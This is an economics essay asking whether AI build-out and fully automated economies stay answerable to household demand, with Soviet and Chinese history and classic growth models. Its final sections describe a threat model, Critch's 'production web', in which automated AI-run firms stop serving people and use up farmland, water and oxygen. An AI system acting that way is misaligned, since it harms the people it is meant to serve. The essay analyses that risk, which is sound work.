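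Investors fund companies that they expect to earn money one day, so their funding reflects what they believe households and firms will want. They can also withhold funding. By 30 October the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that includes many technology firms, had fallen about 10% from its peak, and the next day the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). At the third quarter's rate of loss, $20 billion would last OpenAI less than six months.

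But an investor's belief about future customers is a weaker check on a company than actual customers are. Some investors buy shares because they expect to sell them to someone more optimistic. Others may hope that one company will face so little competition that customers have to accept its terms, which is what consumer sovereignty is supposed to prevent. Once a company has the cash, investors who change their minds can sell their shares to each other but usually cannot get their money back from the company. At Anthropic, the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most questions that go to shareholders.

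### A supplier that finances its customer

In November 2025 Microsoft announced an agreement with Anthropic and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing capacity, which would run on Nvidia's chips.

Suppose Nvidia pays Anthropic the full $10 billion for new shares, and Anthropic uses the money to pay Microsoft for computing. Microsoft spends, say, $6 billion of it on Nvidia's chips and keeps the rest for buildings, electricity and profit. Nvidia now owns the shares and reports $6 billion of sales. The statisticians ignore the purchase of shares and treat Anthropic's computing bill as an intermediate purchase. They record the $6 billion of chips as Microsoft's investment, although no household has needed to buy anything yet.

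How worrying this is depends on how much of Anthropic's spending its suppliers fund. Nvidia and Microsoft together promised at most half of the $30 billion Anthropic agreed to spend, so the other half or more has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue has since grown to more than $30 billion every six months. Even so, its suppliers are making further investments. In November 2026 Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Observer. All four sell Anthropic chips or computing, or supply companies that do.

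Suppliers often help their customers pay, as car makers do when they lend money to drivers. But a driver repays the loan from her wages, which do not depend on how well the car maker does. Nvidia can earn a return on its investment in Anthropic only if the AI business succeeds. If it fails, Nvidia loses the value of its shares in Anthropic and a large customer at the same time. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, suffered similar losses around 2001. It had lent money to young telephone companies to buy its equipment, and when several of them went bankrupt, it lost both the loans and the orders.

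Such deals also make sales figures harder to interpret. Other firms can normally use Nvidia's order book to judge worldwide demand for computing, but when Nvidia has paid for some of the orders itself, the order book partly reflects its own optimism. Suppliers can also become less optimistic. Nvidia had planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI but later reduced this to perhaps $30 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

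### A test for over-investment

*Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (1989), by Andrew Abel, Gregory Mankiw, Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser, provides a general test of whether an economy invests too much. It compares the income that capital earns each year with the amount invested in new capital. If capital always earns more than is invested, the economy is not over-investing. If it always earns less, the economy is over-investing, and everyone could consume more, now and later, by investing less.

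Each year, the following two imaginary economies both grow by 3% and lose 5% of their capital to wear. To keep up, each has to invest an amount equal to 8% of its capital every year.

| | Lean economy | Overbuilt economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 300 | 500 |
| Yearly income from capital, before allowing for wear | 33 | 35 |
| Yearly investment (8% of capital) | 24 | 40 |
| Left over for the owners | 9 | −5 |

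In the lean economy, owners receive 9 a year more than they put in. Reducing the capital by 10 would save 0.8 a year in upkeep but lower output by about 1.1, so people could consume more now but would have less every year after that. In the overbuilt economy, owners have to put in 5 a year more than their capital earns, forever. Reducing the capital by 10 would save 0.8 a year in upkeep and lower output by only about 0.7, so people could consume the 10 now and have about 0.1 more every year after that.

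Suppose an economy grows steadily at rate g, and its capital K wears out at rate δ and earns a return r after wear. Capital earns (r + δ)K and investment takes (g + δ)K, so the owners are left with (r − g)K. The test is therefore whether the return on capital is higher than the growth rate. Abel and his colleagues' version uses amounts that statisticians record, and it still works when returns are uncertain and it's unclear which interest rate to use for r.

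The test is closely related to whether firms serve households. When capital yields more than is reinvested in it, goods flow from firms to people who can consume them. When reinvestment always exceeds the yield, everything capital yields goes back into production. The test doesn't show which people get the goods, so an economy could pass it even if a handful of owners received the whole surplus.

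Abel and his colleagues found that the United States passed the test in every year from 1929 to 1985, and that six other rich countries passed from 1960 to 1984. François Geerolf disputed this in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency* (2018). Abel's group had counted as capital income both rent from land, which investment doesn't produce, and some of what self-employed people earn by working. Using newer data on both, Geerolf found that no rich country clearly passed and that Japan and South Korea had clearly over-invested. In the United States today, capital income is around 40% of national income and private investment is 17.7% of GDP. Geerolf's corrections would narrow that gap, but these rough figures give no sign that the American economy as a whole is over-investing.

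The four big builders look much worse by the same calculation. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent almost all the cash from their operations on property and equipment. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies that the largest data-centre owners would put in more than they got out, like the overbuilt economy.

That only suggests a problem, because the test was designed for a whole economy. A single industry can draw on others while it grows. Nearly every new industry, from railways to electricity, took more money from investors in its early years than it paid back, and that money came from profits made elsewhere. A whole economy cannot do this, except by borrowing from abroad. The test's condition must also always hold, and two or three years of heavy building are far too short to show that. However, most of the builders' cash came from older businesses, so the shortfall on AI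 investment alone is larger than the sum shows.

### Failed bets and investment without customers

If households and the firms that serve them don't buy enough AI, the build-out will fail as an investment, as the American fibre-optic build-out of the late 1990s did. Telecommunications companies laid far more cable than anyone needed. It took several years for weak household demand to stop them. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, their investors lost most of their money, and spending on new cable collapsed. Other companies then bought the unused capacity cheaply, and people later streamed films over it.

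If the AI build-out failed, it would probably leave less behind than the fibre build-out did. Fibre stays useful for decades, but AI chips last only a few years, so mainly the buildings and power connections would remain.

Households also bear some of the cost before the outcome is known. According to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, construction of business structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and firms in some regions cannot find construction workers. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades. The article also cites a common view that AI borrowing explains most of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates, though its author isn't sure he agrees. If that view is right, people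 who want a mortgage are competing with data centres for loans. This is a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since AI companies are outbidding households for things that households need.

A failed bet still fits the consumer sovereignty argument reasonably well, since consumer demand ultimately decides the outcome and investors who misjudged it lose their money. The argument does not account for investment that never needs households, in which computing is used mainly to build more computing and whoever controls it is content to continue. Bankruptcy would not end such investment, because it would not depend on sales.

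In the early years, a bet on future customers and a build-out that didn't depend on them would look much alike from outside, with investment rising and owners receiving little. One way to tell them apart would be to look at what the customers do with the computing. At present the evidence points to a bet on customers. Anthropic's revenue comes largely from firms with customers of their own, and share prices fell in October when investors doubted that the spending would pay. But in Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's registration statement, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The company expects to sell the resulting models, so this too is a bet on customers. It would stop being one only if better AI became worth building whether or not anyone bought it, or if someone other than investors decided how much to build, as planners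 did in the Soviet Union.

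## The Soviet Union and China: growth with little household consumption

For decades the Soviet Union and China built factories, dams and steelworks while their households bought an unusually small share of what the economy produced. In the Soviet Union, planners told factories what to make. China has had competing firms and well-stocked shops for much of the period since the 1980s, but its banks and officials steered a large part of the country's income into construction and industry. These two cases are the best evidence of how far, and for how long, an economy's output can differ from what households want to buy.

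### Steel before shoes

Soviet plans divided industry into producer goods, such as steel, machine tools and power stations, and consumer goods, such as shoes and bread. Starting with the first five-year plan in 1928, Soviet planners gave priority to producer goods. Investment rose from 8% of output in 1928 to more than 20% in the mid-1930s, according to *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001).

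Household consumption fell from four fifths of national spending in 1913 to just over half in 1940, as Harrison (2016) reports in *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941*. Output per person grew by about half over the same period. If the average person produced 100 in 1913 and consumed 80 of it, by 1940 she produced 150 and consumed a little under 80. Almost all of the increase went into investment, the government and the army.

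The Soviet economy was designed so that premise 1, that firms live on sales, did not hold. The state bank lent a factory whatever it needed to meet its output target, even if its costs exceeded its revenue. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. In 1931 the minister for industry, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, proposed that factories buy their supplies on a wholesale market and cover their costs with payments from satisfied buyers. Harrison writes that Stalin and his prime minister, Molotov, did not want to give up control over who got what. In 1933 the Communist Party's leadership dismissed Ordzhonikidze's radical advisers, and the proposal went no further.

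The state also put its own claim on grain ahead of the peasants'. Peasant families used to decide how much of their grain to eat and sell the rest. After the state forced about 25 million peasant farms into collectives, each collective first delivered what the state required, and its members shared whatever remained. When the harvest failed in 1932, about six million people died in the famine that followed.

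Without customers, the planners also lost a check on their own figures. They measured growth in 1926–27 prices, but a factory could get a higher price for a new product because of inflation. Davies, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *The Soviet economy*, explain that an aircraft factory could inflate its measured output this way with every new design, while a bakery making the same loaf every year hardly could. The priority industries therefore appeared to grow faster than they did. Official figures put material production in 1940 at more than five times its 1928 level, while Western estimates put total output at about twice its 1928 level.

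### Consumption later

Grigory Fel'dman, an economist at the Soviet planning agency, gave a reason to think households would eventually gain from this. A country that uses its machines to make more machines will have more of them later, which it can then use to make consumer goods such as shoes.

In a hypothetical example, three countries each start with 20 machines that make machines and 80 that make consumer goods. Each machine-making machine produces half a new machine a year, each consumer-goods machine produces one unit of goods a year, and no machine wears out. The countries differ only in how many of the new machines they use to make more machines.

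| New machines put back into machine-making | Consumer goods at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | New machines a year, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 130 | 193 | 16 |
| 50% | 80 | 121 | 246 | 93 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 577 |

Households in the second country have less than those in the first for six years, and more from the seventh year on. Households in the third country never gain anything, although its industry grows fastest. The speeds are exaggerated, but Fel'dman's case for heavy industry depends on planners eventually switching to consumer goods such as shoes, as they do in the second country but not the third. Households that want these goods cannot force the planners to switch.

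Allen tested the argument with a simulation of the Soviet economy. In the simulation, raising the share of producer goods used to make more producer goods from 7% to 23%, roughly what the plans did, made total output in 1939 about a third larger. It also raised consumption per person by 1940. Allen argues this worked so quickly because millions of people in the countryside had too little work. New factories employed them without reducing food production much, so the country could make more producer goods and more consumer goods at the same time.

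### Did Soviet households gain?

Scholars still dispute whether Soviet living standards rose in the 1930s. The older view is that they fell. Holzman (1982) thought people probably lived worse in 1940 than in 1928 or even 1913. Gur Ofer, in *Soviet Economic Growth* (1988), found that household consumption per person declined somewhat between 1928 and 1940, although the volume of free education and health care quadrupled.

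Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, argues instead that consumption per person rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. He estimates that the food available per person fell from 2,500 calories a day in the late 1920s to about 2,000 in 1932, then rose to 2,900 by the late 1930s. Davies and colleagues, who wrote after Allen and had long experience of the Soviet archives, still conclude that growth "was not reflected in higher living standards".

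The disagreement is partly about method. Earlier scholars adjusted consumer spending for inflation, which is hard to do when a loaf is cheap in a state shop, which may have none, and much more expensive at the market. Allen avoided this problem by adding up quantities of farm and factory goods. The choice of final year also matters, because war preparations diverted resources from consumption at the very end of the decade.

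A rise in the average can also hide losses. Allen agrees that real wages fell in most urban jobs. In his account, the average rose mainly because people moved to the cities, where even a reduced wage bought more than a peasant had. Suppose 80 peasants consume 50 each and 20 city workers consume 100 each, for an average of 60. Twenty peasants then move to the city, and consumption per city worker falls to 90. The average rises to 66, although the remaining peasants still consume 50 each and the original city workers consume 10 less than before.

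If those twenty had moved because they preferred the city, their move could count as a gain. But Davies and colleagues write that famine drove millions of peasants off the land in the early 1930s. Those peasants' higher consumption in the city is poor evidence that they chose to move.

*Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) compares Stalin's policies with a continuation of the economy's earlier path. It estimates that the policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24% of consumption from 1928 to 1940 and better off by 16% after 1941. Over her lifetime, a person born in 1928 ended up about 1% worse off, not counting the harm from political repression. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed alternative, and Allen thinks a capitalist Russia would have done badly.

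The two sides disagree less about how the gains were divided. Even by Allen's estimates, total output grew by more than 70% between 1928 and 1939, while consumption per person grew by about a quarter. Population growth was too small to explain the difference.

After the war, Soviet households did much better. Household consumption per person grew by almost 5% a year in the 1950s, according to Holzman. Ofer describes almost three decades of faster consumption growth after 1950 as a revolution in the standard of living, though growth then tapered off. Allen puts the food supply in 1970 on a par with Western Europe's. Households became better off even as consumption's share of output fell, because the economy was growing fast enough to make up for their shrinking share. Ofer's figures, which include free education and health care, show that share falling from 73% in 1928 to 64% in 1950 and 55%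 in 1980.

Soviet households were still much poorer than the country's output would suggest. In 1976, Soviet output per person was about 45% of the American level, but consumption per person was only about a third. Ofer adds that this comparison makes Soviet consumers look better off than they were, because it leaves out the queues, shortages and lack of choice.

### Why Soviet growth faded

Soviet growth relied mostly on adding more capital and more workers, and the returns to capital fell. From 1950 to 1960 the capital stock grew by 9.5% a year and output by 5.7%. From 1980 to 1985 capital still grew by 6.3% a year, but output grew by only 2.0%. As Ofer points out, a country whose capital grows faster than its output has to invest a growing share of that output to keep capital growing at the same rate. By 1980 fixed investment took more than a quarter of output and defence around 15%, so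 any further increase in investment had to come mostly from households' share.

Economists disagree about why the returns fell. Easterly and Fischer (1994), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, note that Japan and South Korea also grew by piling up capital and did not stagnate. They conclude that Soviet machines were unusually bad at replacing workers, so each additional machine added less to output once workers became scarce. Allen agrees that the country ran out of spare workers. The share of first-shift jobs that factories couldn't fill rose from 1% in 1960 to more than 12% in 1985. But he blames the falling returns on the planners' decisions, above all to refit old factories and to spend huge sums on oil and mines in Siberia.

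Ofer also links the slowdown to household consumption. When growth slowed, the planners cut consumer goods first, which left workers with less to buy with their pay and less reason to work hard. Households could not direct production through their spending, but their reduced effort at work slowed growth further.

The Soviet economy kept household consumption low for about sixty years. Its growth slowed for two decades but did not stop. Davies and colleagues argue that the economy collapsed only when the country's central political institutions fell apart after 1987.

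### China's small household share

China's case is closer to the argument about firms, because most Chinese firms sell on markets. The table gives household consumption and investment as shares of GDP. Investment here includes public investment, such as roads, and new housing. The Chinese consumption shares for 2010 and 2024 come from CEIC's *China Private Consumption*, and the other figures are approximate.

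| | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, household consumption | 47% | 34.9% | 39.9% |
| China, investment | 34% | 47% | 40% |
| United States, household consumption | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| United States, investment | 24% | 19% | 22% |
| World, household consumption | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| World, investment | 25% | 25% | 26% |

In 2010 Chinese households bought barely a third of what the country produced, less than firms and governments spent on investment. Households' share is higher in rich countries. It is also higher in other upper-middle-income countries, where *Does a weak social safety net hold back private consumption in China?* puts the average at 48%, compared with 40% in China in 2024.

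Rhodium Group's *No Quick Fixes* (2024) notes that China's leaders made a shift towards household consumption a stated priority in 2004, but that the economy still depended on investment and exports twenty years later.

The investment figures make households' share look smaller than it was, because statisticians count a new flat as investment even when a family buys it to live in. A good part of China's building boom was housing, but the Soviet Union put less than a fifth of its investment into homes, according to Ofer, compared with more than a quarter in Western Europe.

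### How income reached firms instead of households

Household consumption depends on how much income households receive and how much of it they spend. In round numbers, Chinese households receive about 60% of national income and spend two thirds of it, so their consumption is 40% of national income. American households receive about 75% and spend roughly nine tenths of it, so theirs is 68%. If Chinese households spent the same fraction of their income as Americans, their consumption would rise to about 55% of national income. If they instead received the American share of income but kept saving at their current rate, it would rise to 50%. High saving therefore explains more of the gap than households' low share of income does.

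Families save partly because they expect to pay for illness, old age and their children's schooling themselves. Better public provision seems to reduce this saving. *Does a weak social safety net hold back private consumption in China?* reports that China's social spending has more than doubled as a share of GDP since 2010, and that this contributed to a fall in household saving and a rise in consumption.

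Households' savings then paid for much of the investment, on terms that favoured the borrowers. Until 2015 the government capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. A family with 100,000 yuan in a bank at 2%, when it could have earned 5% without the cap, lost 3,000 yuan a year. A state-owned steelmaker that borrowed the same money cheaply gained about as much. This subsidy from savers let the steelmaker keep going with fewer sales than it would otherwise have needed.

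Local officials in China added to the construction. They won promotion partly by producing growth, and building an industrial park raised local GDP at once, whether or not anyone needed the park. They could raise money by selling land to developers, and they set up companies to borrow more than their budgets allowed. An official who expected to move to another city within five years had little reason to ask whether the park would ever fill.

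The remaining buyers were abroad. Around 2007, China's exports exceeded its imports by nearly 9% of GDP. A factory in Shenzhen that makes televisions for Ohio still depends on households to buy them, which is consistent with premise 3. But those households are in Ohio, and what the workers in Shenzhen would like to buy hardly affects what the factory makes.

### A small share of a growing total

The main reply to the claim that Chinese households lost out is that their consumption has grown by more than 8% a year after inflation this century, the fastest rate in any major economy. Ruchir Sharma, the chair of the investment firm Rockefeller International, made this case in a Financial Times column cited by People's Daily's *China's consumer spending growth among world's highest* (2025). He argued that consumption is a low share of China's GDP because investment has been exceptionally high.

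People's Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in making this claim, but other figures support it. World Bank data republished in NationStat's *China Final consumption expenditure* show that total consumption, including the government's, rose almost tenfold after inflation between 1995 and 2024, which is also about 8% a year. Even from 2000 to 2010, the decade when the household share fell most, the economy grew about 2.7-fold, so household consumption roughly doubled.

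This is good evidence that living standards can rise while the share falls. In the terms of Kulveit and colleagues, Chinese households went through something like relative disempowerment in those years while growing much richer.

Chinese households may have got less than they could have. Yu and Guo, writing for the Chinese research institute CF40, put consumption per person in China at 17.1% of the American level and 59.6% of the Mexican level after adjusting for prices. Mexico is at a similar stage of development, but its households consume 70.3% of GDP, compared with 39.1% in China in 2023, according to figures in the newsletter Pekingnology.

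A Mexican family thus consumes far more than a Chinese family, although the two economies are of similar size per person. But Mexico has grown slowly for decades, and if Chinese consumption per person keeps growing five percentage points a year faster, it will pass Mexico's in about eleven years. Which country has served its households better depends on how one weighs people who were old in 2005 against people who will be young in 2035. Chinese savers did not freely choose to give up consumption for later growth, since part of that sacrifice was forced on them by the cap on deposit rates.

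A high share can also be a sign of hardship, as it was in the American Depression. The highest in CEIC's series, 70.8%, was in 1962, just after a famine killed tens of millions of people.

### Foreign buyers, debt and empty flats

China's dependence on foreign households became a problem in 2008. The financial crisis cut demand in the United States and Europe, and by early 2009 the Chinese government estimated that about 20 million migrant workers had lost their jobs. It responded with a 4 trillion yuan spending programme, much of it for railways, roads and other construction, and told banks to lend. Investment replaced the lost foreign demand, which is why its share in the table peaks around 2010. A government with control over its banks could keep an economy growing despite the fall in demand from its final buyers, at least for a few years.

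China's investment later yielded less growth. In 2010 China invested about 47% of GDP and grew by more than 10%, so each additional yuan of yearly output took about 4.4 yuan of investment. In 2024 it invested about 40% and grew by 5%, so the same gain took about 8 yuan. Growth normally slows as a country catches up and its workforce shrinks, so waste isn't the only cause. Still, an economy that invests 47% of GDP passes the over-investment test only if capital income exceeds 47% of GDP, which would be an unusually large share.

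Borrowing made up for the weaker returns. Total debt roughly doubled relative to GDP between 2008 and 2024. In 2024 the government announced a 10 trillion yuan plan to help local authorities replace debts they had kept off their books.

Large Chinese property developers began to default in 2021. Many families had paid in advance for flats that the developers never finished, and others had most of their savings in homes that lost value. Builders had taken high prices as a sign that people needed more flats, but many buyers had wanted somewhere to put their money, partly because bank deposits paid so little interest.

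Exports then became more important again. China's surplus in goods passed $1 trillion in 2025, even though the United States had raised tariffs steeply and bought less, because Chinese exporters found other customers. But China can sustain a surplus of that size only if other countries keep accepting it, and the European Union, Brazil and others have raised tariffs on Chinese cars or steel.

### What the comparisons leave out

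The Soviet Union shows that a state can hold household consumption down for decades, but it is weak evidence about what firms would do if they had to raise their own money. A private company run like a Soviet steelworks would run out of lenders unless a government or very patient investors backed it. China is a better comparison because its firms compete for customers, but its growth also relied on a state that could direct banks and limit what savers earned.

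Both economies also needed workers, which gave households some power even when their spending gave them little. In China, factories drew on a large supply of workers from the countryside until around 2010. As that supply ran short, employers had to pay more, which would not happen in an economy that needed no workers. Household consumption's share of GDP began to recover at about the same time, but rising social spending also contributed, so the timing doesn't prove that scarce labour was the cause.

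Even Stalin's government responded to discontent among some workers. According to Harrison, the security police regularly sampled the mood of employees in large factories and government offices and reported it to Stalin, who sent extra supplies where people were discontented. Collective farmers, whom the state could force to work for little or nothing, got no such attention, and they were the ones who starved in the famine.

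## Model economies in which machines produce for machines

Even Stalin's planners had to feed the people who ran the steelworks. If machines could do all the work, production might not depend on households even for labor. A mine could sell steel to a robot factory and buy robots from it indefinitely, without any person buying anything. Premise 2, that every chain of sales ends with a final buyer, would then hold only in the statisticians' sense, which counts a firm that buys a long-lasting robot as a final buyer. It would fail in Ford's sense, which requires the final buyer to be a person or a government, because the chain would never reach one.

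### Growth while consumption shrinks

Michael Tugan-Baranowsky, in *Studien zur Theorie und Geschichte der Handelskrisen in England* (1901), a book on English trade crises, came close to arguing that an economy in which machines produce for machines could work. Many writers of his time thought crises occurred because workers were too poor to buy what the factories made, which left goods unsold. Tugan-Baranowsky replied that factories also buy from each other. When a machine replaces a worker, the worker's family buys less bread, but the machine needs coal, oil and repairs. The Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), quotes his conclusion that consumption could go down "while at the same time the aggregate social demand for commodities grows". His one condition was that industries grow in the right proportions. If ironworks expand faster than the firms that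 use iron, iron piles up, and he thought mistakes of this kind caused the crises.

In one numerical scheme from *Theoretical Foundations of Marxism* (1905), employers cut each worker's pay by 25% a year. The owners keep their own consumption constant and invest the rest of their profits.

| Output | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of production (machines, coal, iron) | 2,720 | 3,312 | 4,309 |
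| Consumer goods for workers | 680 | 621 | 611 |
| Consumer goods for owners | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 4,000 | 4,533 | 5,520 |

All output is sold. In year 2, industry uses up the 2,720 worth of machines, coal and iron from year 1, and wages come to exactly 680, enough to buy the workers' goods. Total wages fall more slowly than pay per worker because the growing industries hire more people.

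Net output, which excludes the means of production used up each year, grows by 38%, from 1,600 to 2,208, while consumer goods fall from 1,280 to 1,211. Their share of net output drops from 80% to 55%. Soviet household consumption fell by about as much between 1913 and 1940, but in this scheme the drop takes two years.

The Soviet politician and economist Nikolai Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes the most extreme version of the argument, by Tugan-Baranowsky. In this version, machines replace every worker except one, who keeps all the machinery running. If the owners also limit their own consumption, coal and iron go into producing more coal and iron every year until the mines are empty. Tugan-Baranowsky admitted this might sound like nonsense but insisted it was true.

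### Production without a purpose

Luxemburg asked who such an economy would be for. The owners would be building machines to build more machines, "to no purpose whatever", and she called the result a "merry-go-round in thin air". She also objected that Tugan-Baranowsky had proved nothing about real economies. He could extend his sums indefinitely on paper, but total wages were rising in every capitalist country, as he conceded.

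His best empirical evidence was that mining and machine-building were growing faster than the industries that made consumer goods. Luxemburg cites a simpler explanation by Karl Kautsky, another Marxist. A peasant household once grew its own flax and wove its own linen, whereas hundreds of firms now help make a shirt, including cotton growers, rail makers and builders of steam engines. A larger share of output is therefore sold to other firms, but it is still used to make consumer goods.

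Bukharin disagreed with both Luxemburg and Tugan-Baranowsky. Against Luxemburg, who held that a purely capitalist society could not keep accumulating at all, he argued that expansion creates some of its own demand by adding workers and profits. Against Tugan-Baranowsky, he argued that machinery leads to consumer goods sooner or later. The only exception would be if coal and iron were used only to produce more coal and iron, in which case, he wrote, the one remaining worker might as well "spit at the ceiling all day long". Otherwise, a bigger machine industry means that textile mills produce more linen, which somebody has to buy.

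These are good reasons to think that the industry of their time did not work this way and that nobody would benefit if it did, but they don't reveal a mistake in the arithmetic. *Tugan-Baranowsky and Effective Demand* (2007) notes that Tugan-Baranowsky's approach can be read in the spirit of the economist John Maynard Keynes, with constantly rising investment always able to make up for missing consumer demand. China's investment programme after 2008 did something like this for a few years. It could continue forever only if investors did not care when consumer demand would follow.

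### Von Neumann's growth model

In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann published a model in which an economy reinvests everything beyond bare upkeep. Renaud and Cockshott (2016) explain the model and apply it to robots in *Humans, Robots and Values*. Leontief's input-output method lists final buyers' purchases separately, as f, but von Neumann's model has no such list. It treats workers' food and clothes as inputs for producing labour, much as coal is an input for producing steam.

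In a simplified version that uses Leontief's table of inputs, A, and his list of outputs, x, the model becomes

x = (1 + g)Ax

where g is the growth rate. This period's output has to supply the inputs for the next period, when every industry will be larger by g. If an industry uses up 0.8 units of its product to make one unit, then 1 + g = 1/0.8 = 1.25, and it can grow by 25% a period. With many industries, the calculation finds the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together. Von Neumann showed that at this rate of growth the rate of profit is the same as the growth rate, and that there are prices at which every industry in use earns that profit. His own version is more general, because it lets firms choose between several ways of making a product.

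The equations do not require the labour to be human. If robots do the work, they use steel and electricity instead of the food and clothes that human workers need, and firms still compete, trade and make profits. Renaud and Cockshott write that "there would be prices and profits but there would be no human consumers". Such an economy could grow until it reached the physical limits of the Earth.

### One robot and two tonnes of steel

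In a hypothetical example, a robot produces 2 tonnes of steel and then wears out, and it takes 1.6 tonnes to build a new one. A hundred robots produce 200 tonnes. Replacing them takes 160, which leaves a surplus of 40. If the owners use the surplus to build more robots, they start the next period with 125.

The table shows what happens if the owners instead take some of the steel for their own use, to build houses for example.

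| Share of steel that owners consume | Growth per period | Robots after 5 periods | Robots after 10 periods | Tonnes consumed in period 1 | Tonnes consumed in period 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 305 | 931 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 180 | 325 | 20 | 65 |
| 20% | 0% | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

If the owners reinvest everything, the stock of robots grows to 9.3 times its original size in ten periods, even though nobody consumes any steel. If the owners take 10% of the steel, the stock grows to 3.2 times its original size. If they take 20%, they use up the whole surplus and the stock does not grow. Renaud and Cockshott also describe a version of the no-growth economy, in which the robots' owners spend the entire surplus on luxuries. People who own no robots get nothing in any of the three cases.

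The formula from the over-investment test, (r − g)K, gives the same amounts. The return r is 25%, and the capital K is the first hundred robots, worth 160 tonnes. Owners are therefore left with 40 tonnes if the stock doesn't grow and 20 if it grows by 12.5%. If it grows by 25%, they are left with nothing, whatever their robots are worth.

Owners who consume less also come to own a larger share of the robots. Suppose two owners start with 50 robots each, and one reinvests everything while the other consumes 10% of her steel. After ten periods they have 466 and 162 robots. The second owner's robots have more than tripled, but her share has fallen from half to about a quarter. The first owner now controls most of the robots and uses them only to make more robots.

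This depends on people wanting a fixed share of output. If an owner who starts with 100 robots instead takes a fixed 2 tonnes each period, she has 890 robots after ten periods, against 931 if she takes nothing. She never falls more than 5% behind, because 2 tonnes soon becomes a trivial part of what her robots produce. But an owner who starts with five robots can never add a sixth, because 2 tonnes is her whole surplus. With four robots, she would have to use up her capital to take that much.

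### Who would start such a loop?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagined how a real economy might reach the point where machines produce for machines. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the final customer, a mother, wants to drive her child to football. Each later step removes someone who wanted something other than profit. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time because it raises profits. An automated fund then buys the company, and its batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials for other automated companies.

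Alexander's simplest closed loop has two firms. One uses steel to make mining robots, the other uses mining robots to make steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. With the quantities in the robot example, von Neumann's price would be about 1.79 tonnes of steel per robot. At that price, both firms would earn the same rate of profit, about 11.8% on each firm's part of the work, which compounds to 25% for the full round.

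Alexander argues that nobody would have a reason to build the loop he describes. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones had to sell to companies that sold to people. A rich person could pay for a closed loop, but she would gain nothing from it. He also expects people to remain "the stockholders of last resort", since someone funded the first company, though he isn't sure this is right.

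He accepts that a loop could form by accident. His example is a book on fly genetics whose price rose above $20 million because two booksellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. That did no harm because only a number on a website changed. An accidental production loop would use steel and electricity that somebody had to pay for, so it could last only if it made a profit or nobody was checking the accounts.

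Alexander also worries about long supply chains. If a hundred firms stand between a mine and a household, and each serves its customer slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no household wants. If each firm met 99% of its customer's real needs and the errors multiplied, the chain would meet only 37% of the household's needs. But a firm that supplies the wrong thing tends to lose orders, which corrects many of these errors. The errors that build up are the ones customers can't see, such as those in an insurer's claims handling.

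A person might also set up a non-human owner on purpose. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who leaves money to an automated foundation that supports mathematical research. He thinks this would be harmless, because a foundation with 0.1% of the money would have only 0.1% of the influence. The robot example suggests that the foundation's share, and so its influence, could grow. If it reinvested everything and put off its grants, while everyone else consumed 10% of their steel, it would own more than half of all robots after 66 periods. People might not mind, because the whole economy would by then be nearly 5,000 times its original size. The mines might also run out long before then.

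### Critch's production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which competition creates the loop although nobody wants it. It begins with software that advises managers and turns out to be able to do their jobs. Companies that use it make decisions and deals faster, so their competitors have to use it too. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities then trade more and more with each other and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this network, which Critch calls the production web, needs nothing from any company outside it.

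For a long time households benefit from the web, which sells them huge quantities of goods at very low prices, so regulators who judge companies by their effect on consumers find little to object to. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content. Later the firms no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. This is a shift from relative to absolute disempowerment, in Kulveit and colleagues' terms. If this is possible, cheap and plentiful goods are weak evidence that households still direct production.

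Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the web's business, and the others follow or fall behind. All three versions end the same way, because competition removes slower methods of production whenever faster ones are available, and people are slower than software. He concludes that fixing or shutting down any one company would not be enough.

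### Would firms pay out the proceeds?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why a company that acted for its shareholders would aim to produce as much as possible. It would still automate everything, join the network and produce efficiently, but it would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished, for example by paying them out. Christiano agreed that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal, but he did not see why it should determine what ultimately happens to the wealth.

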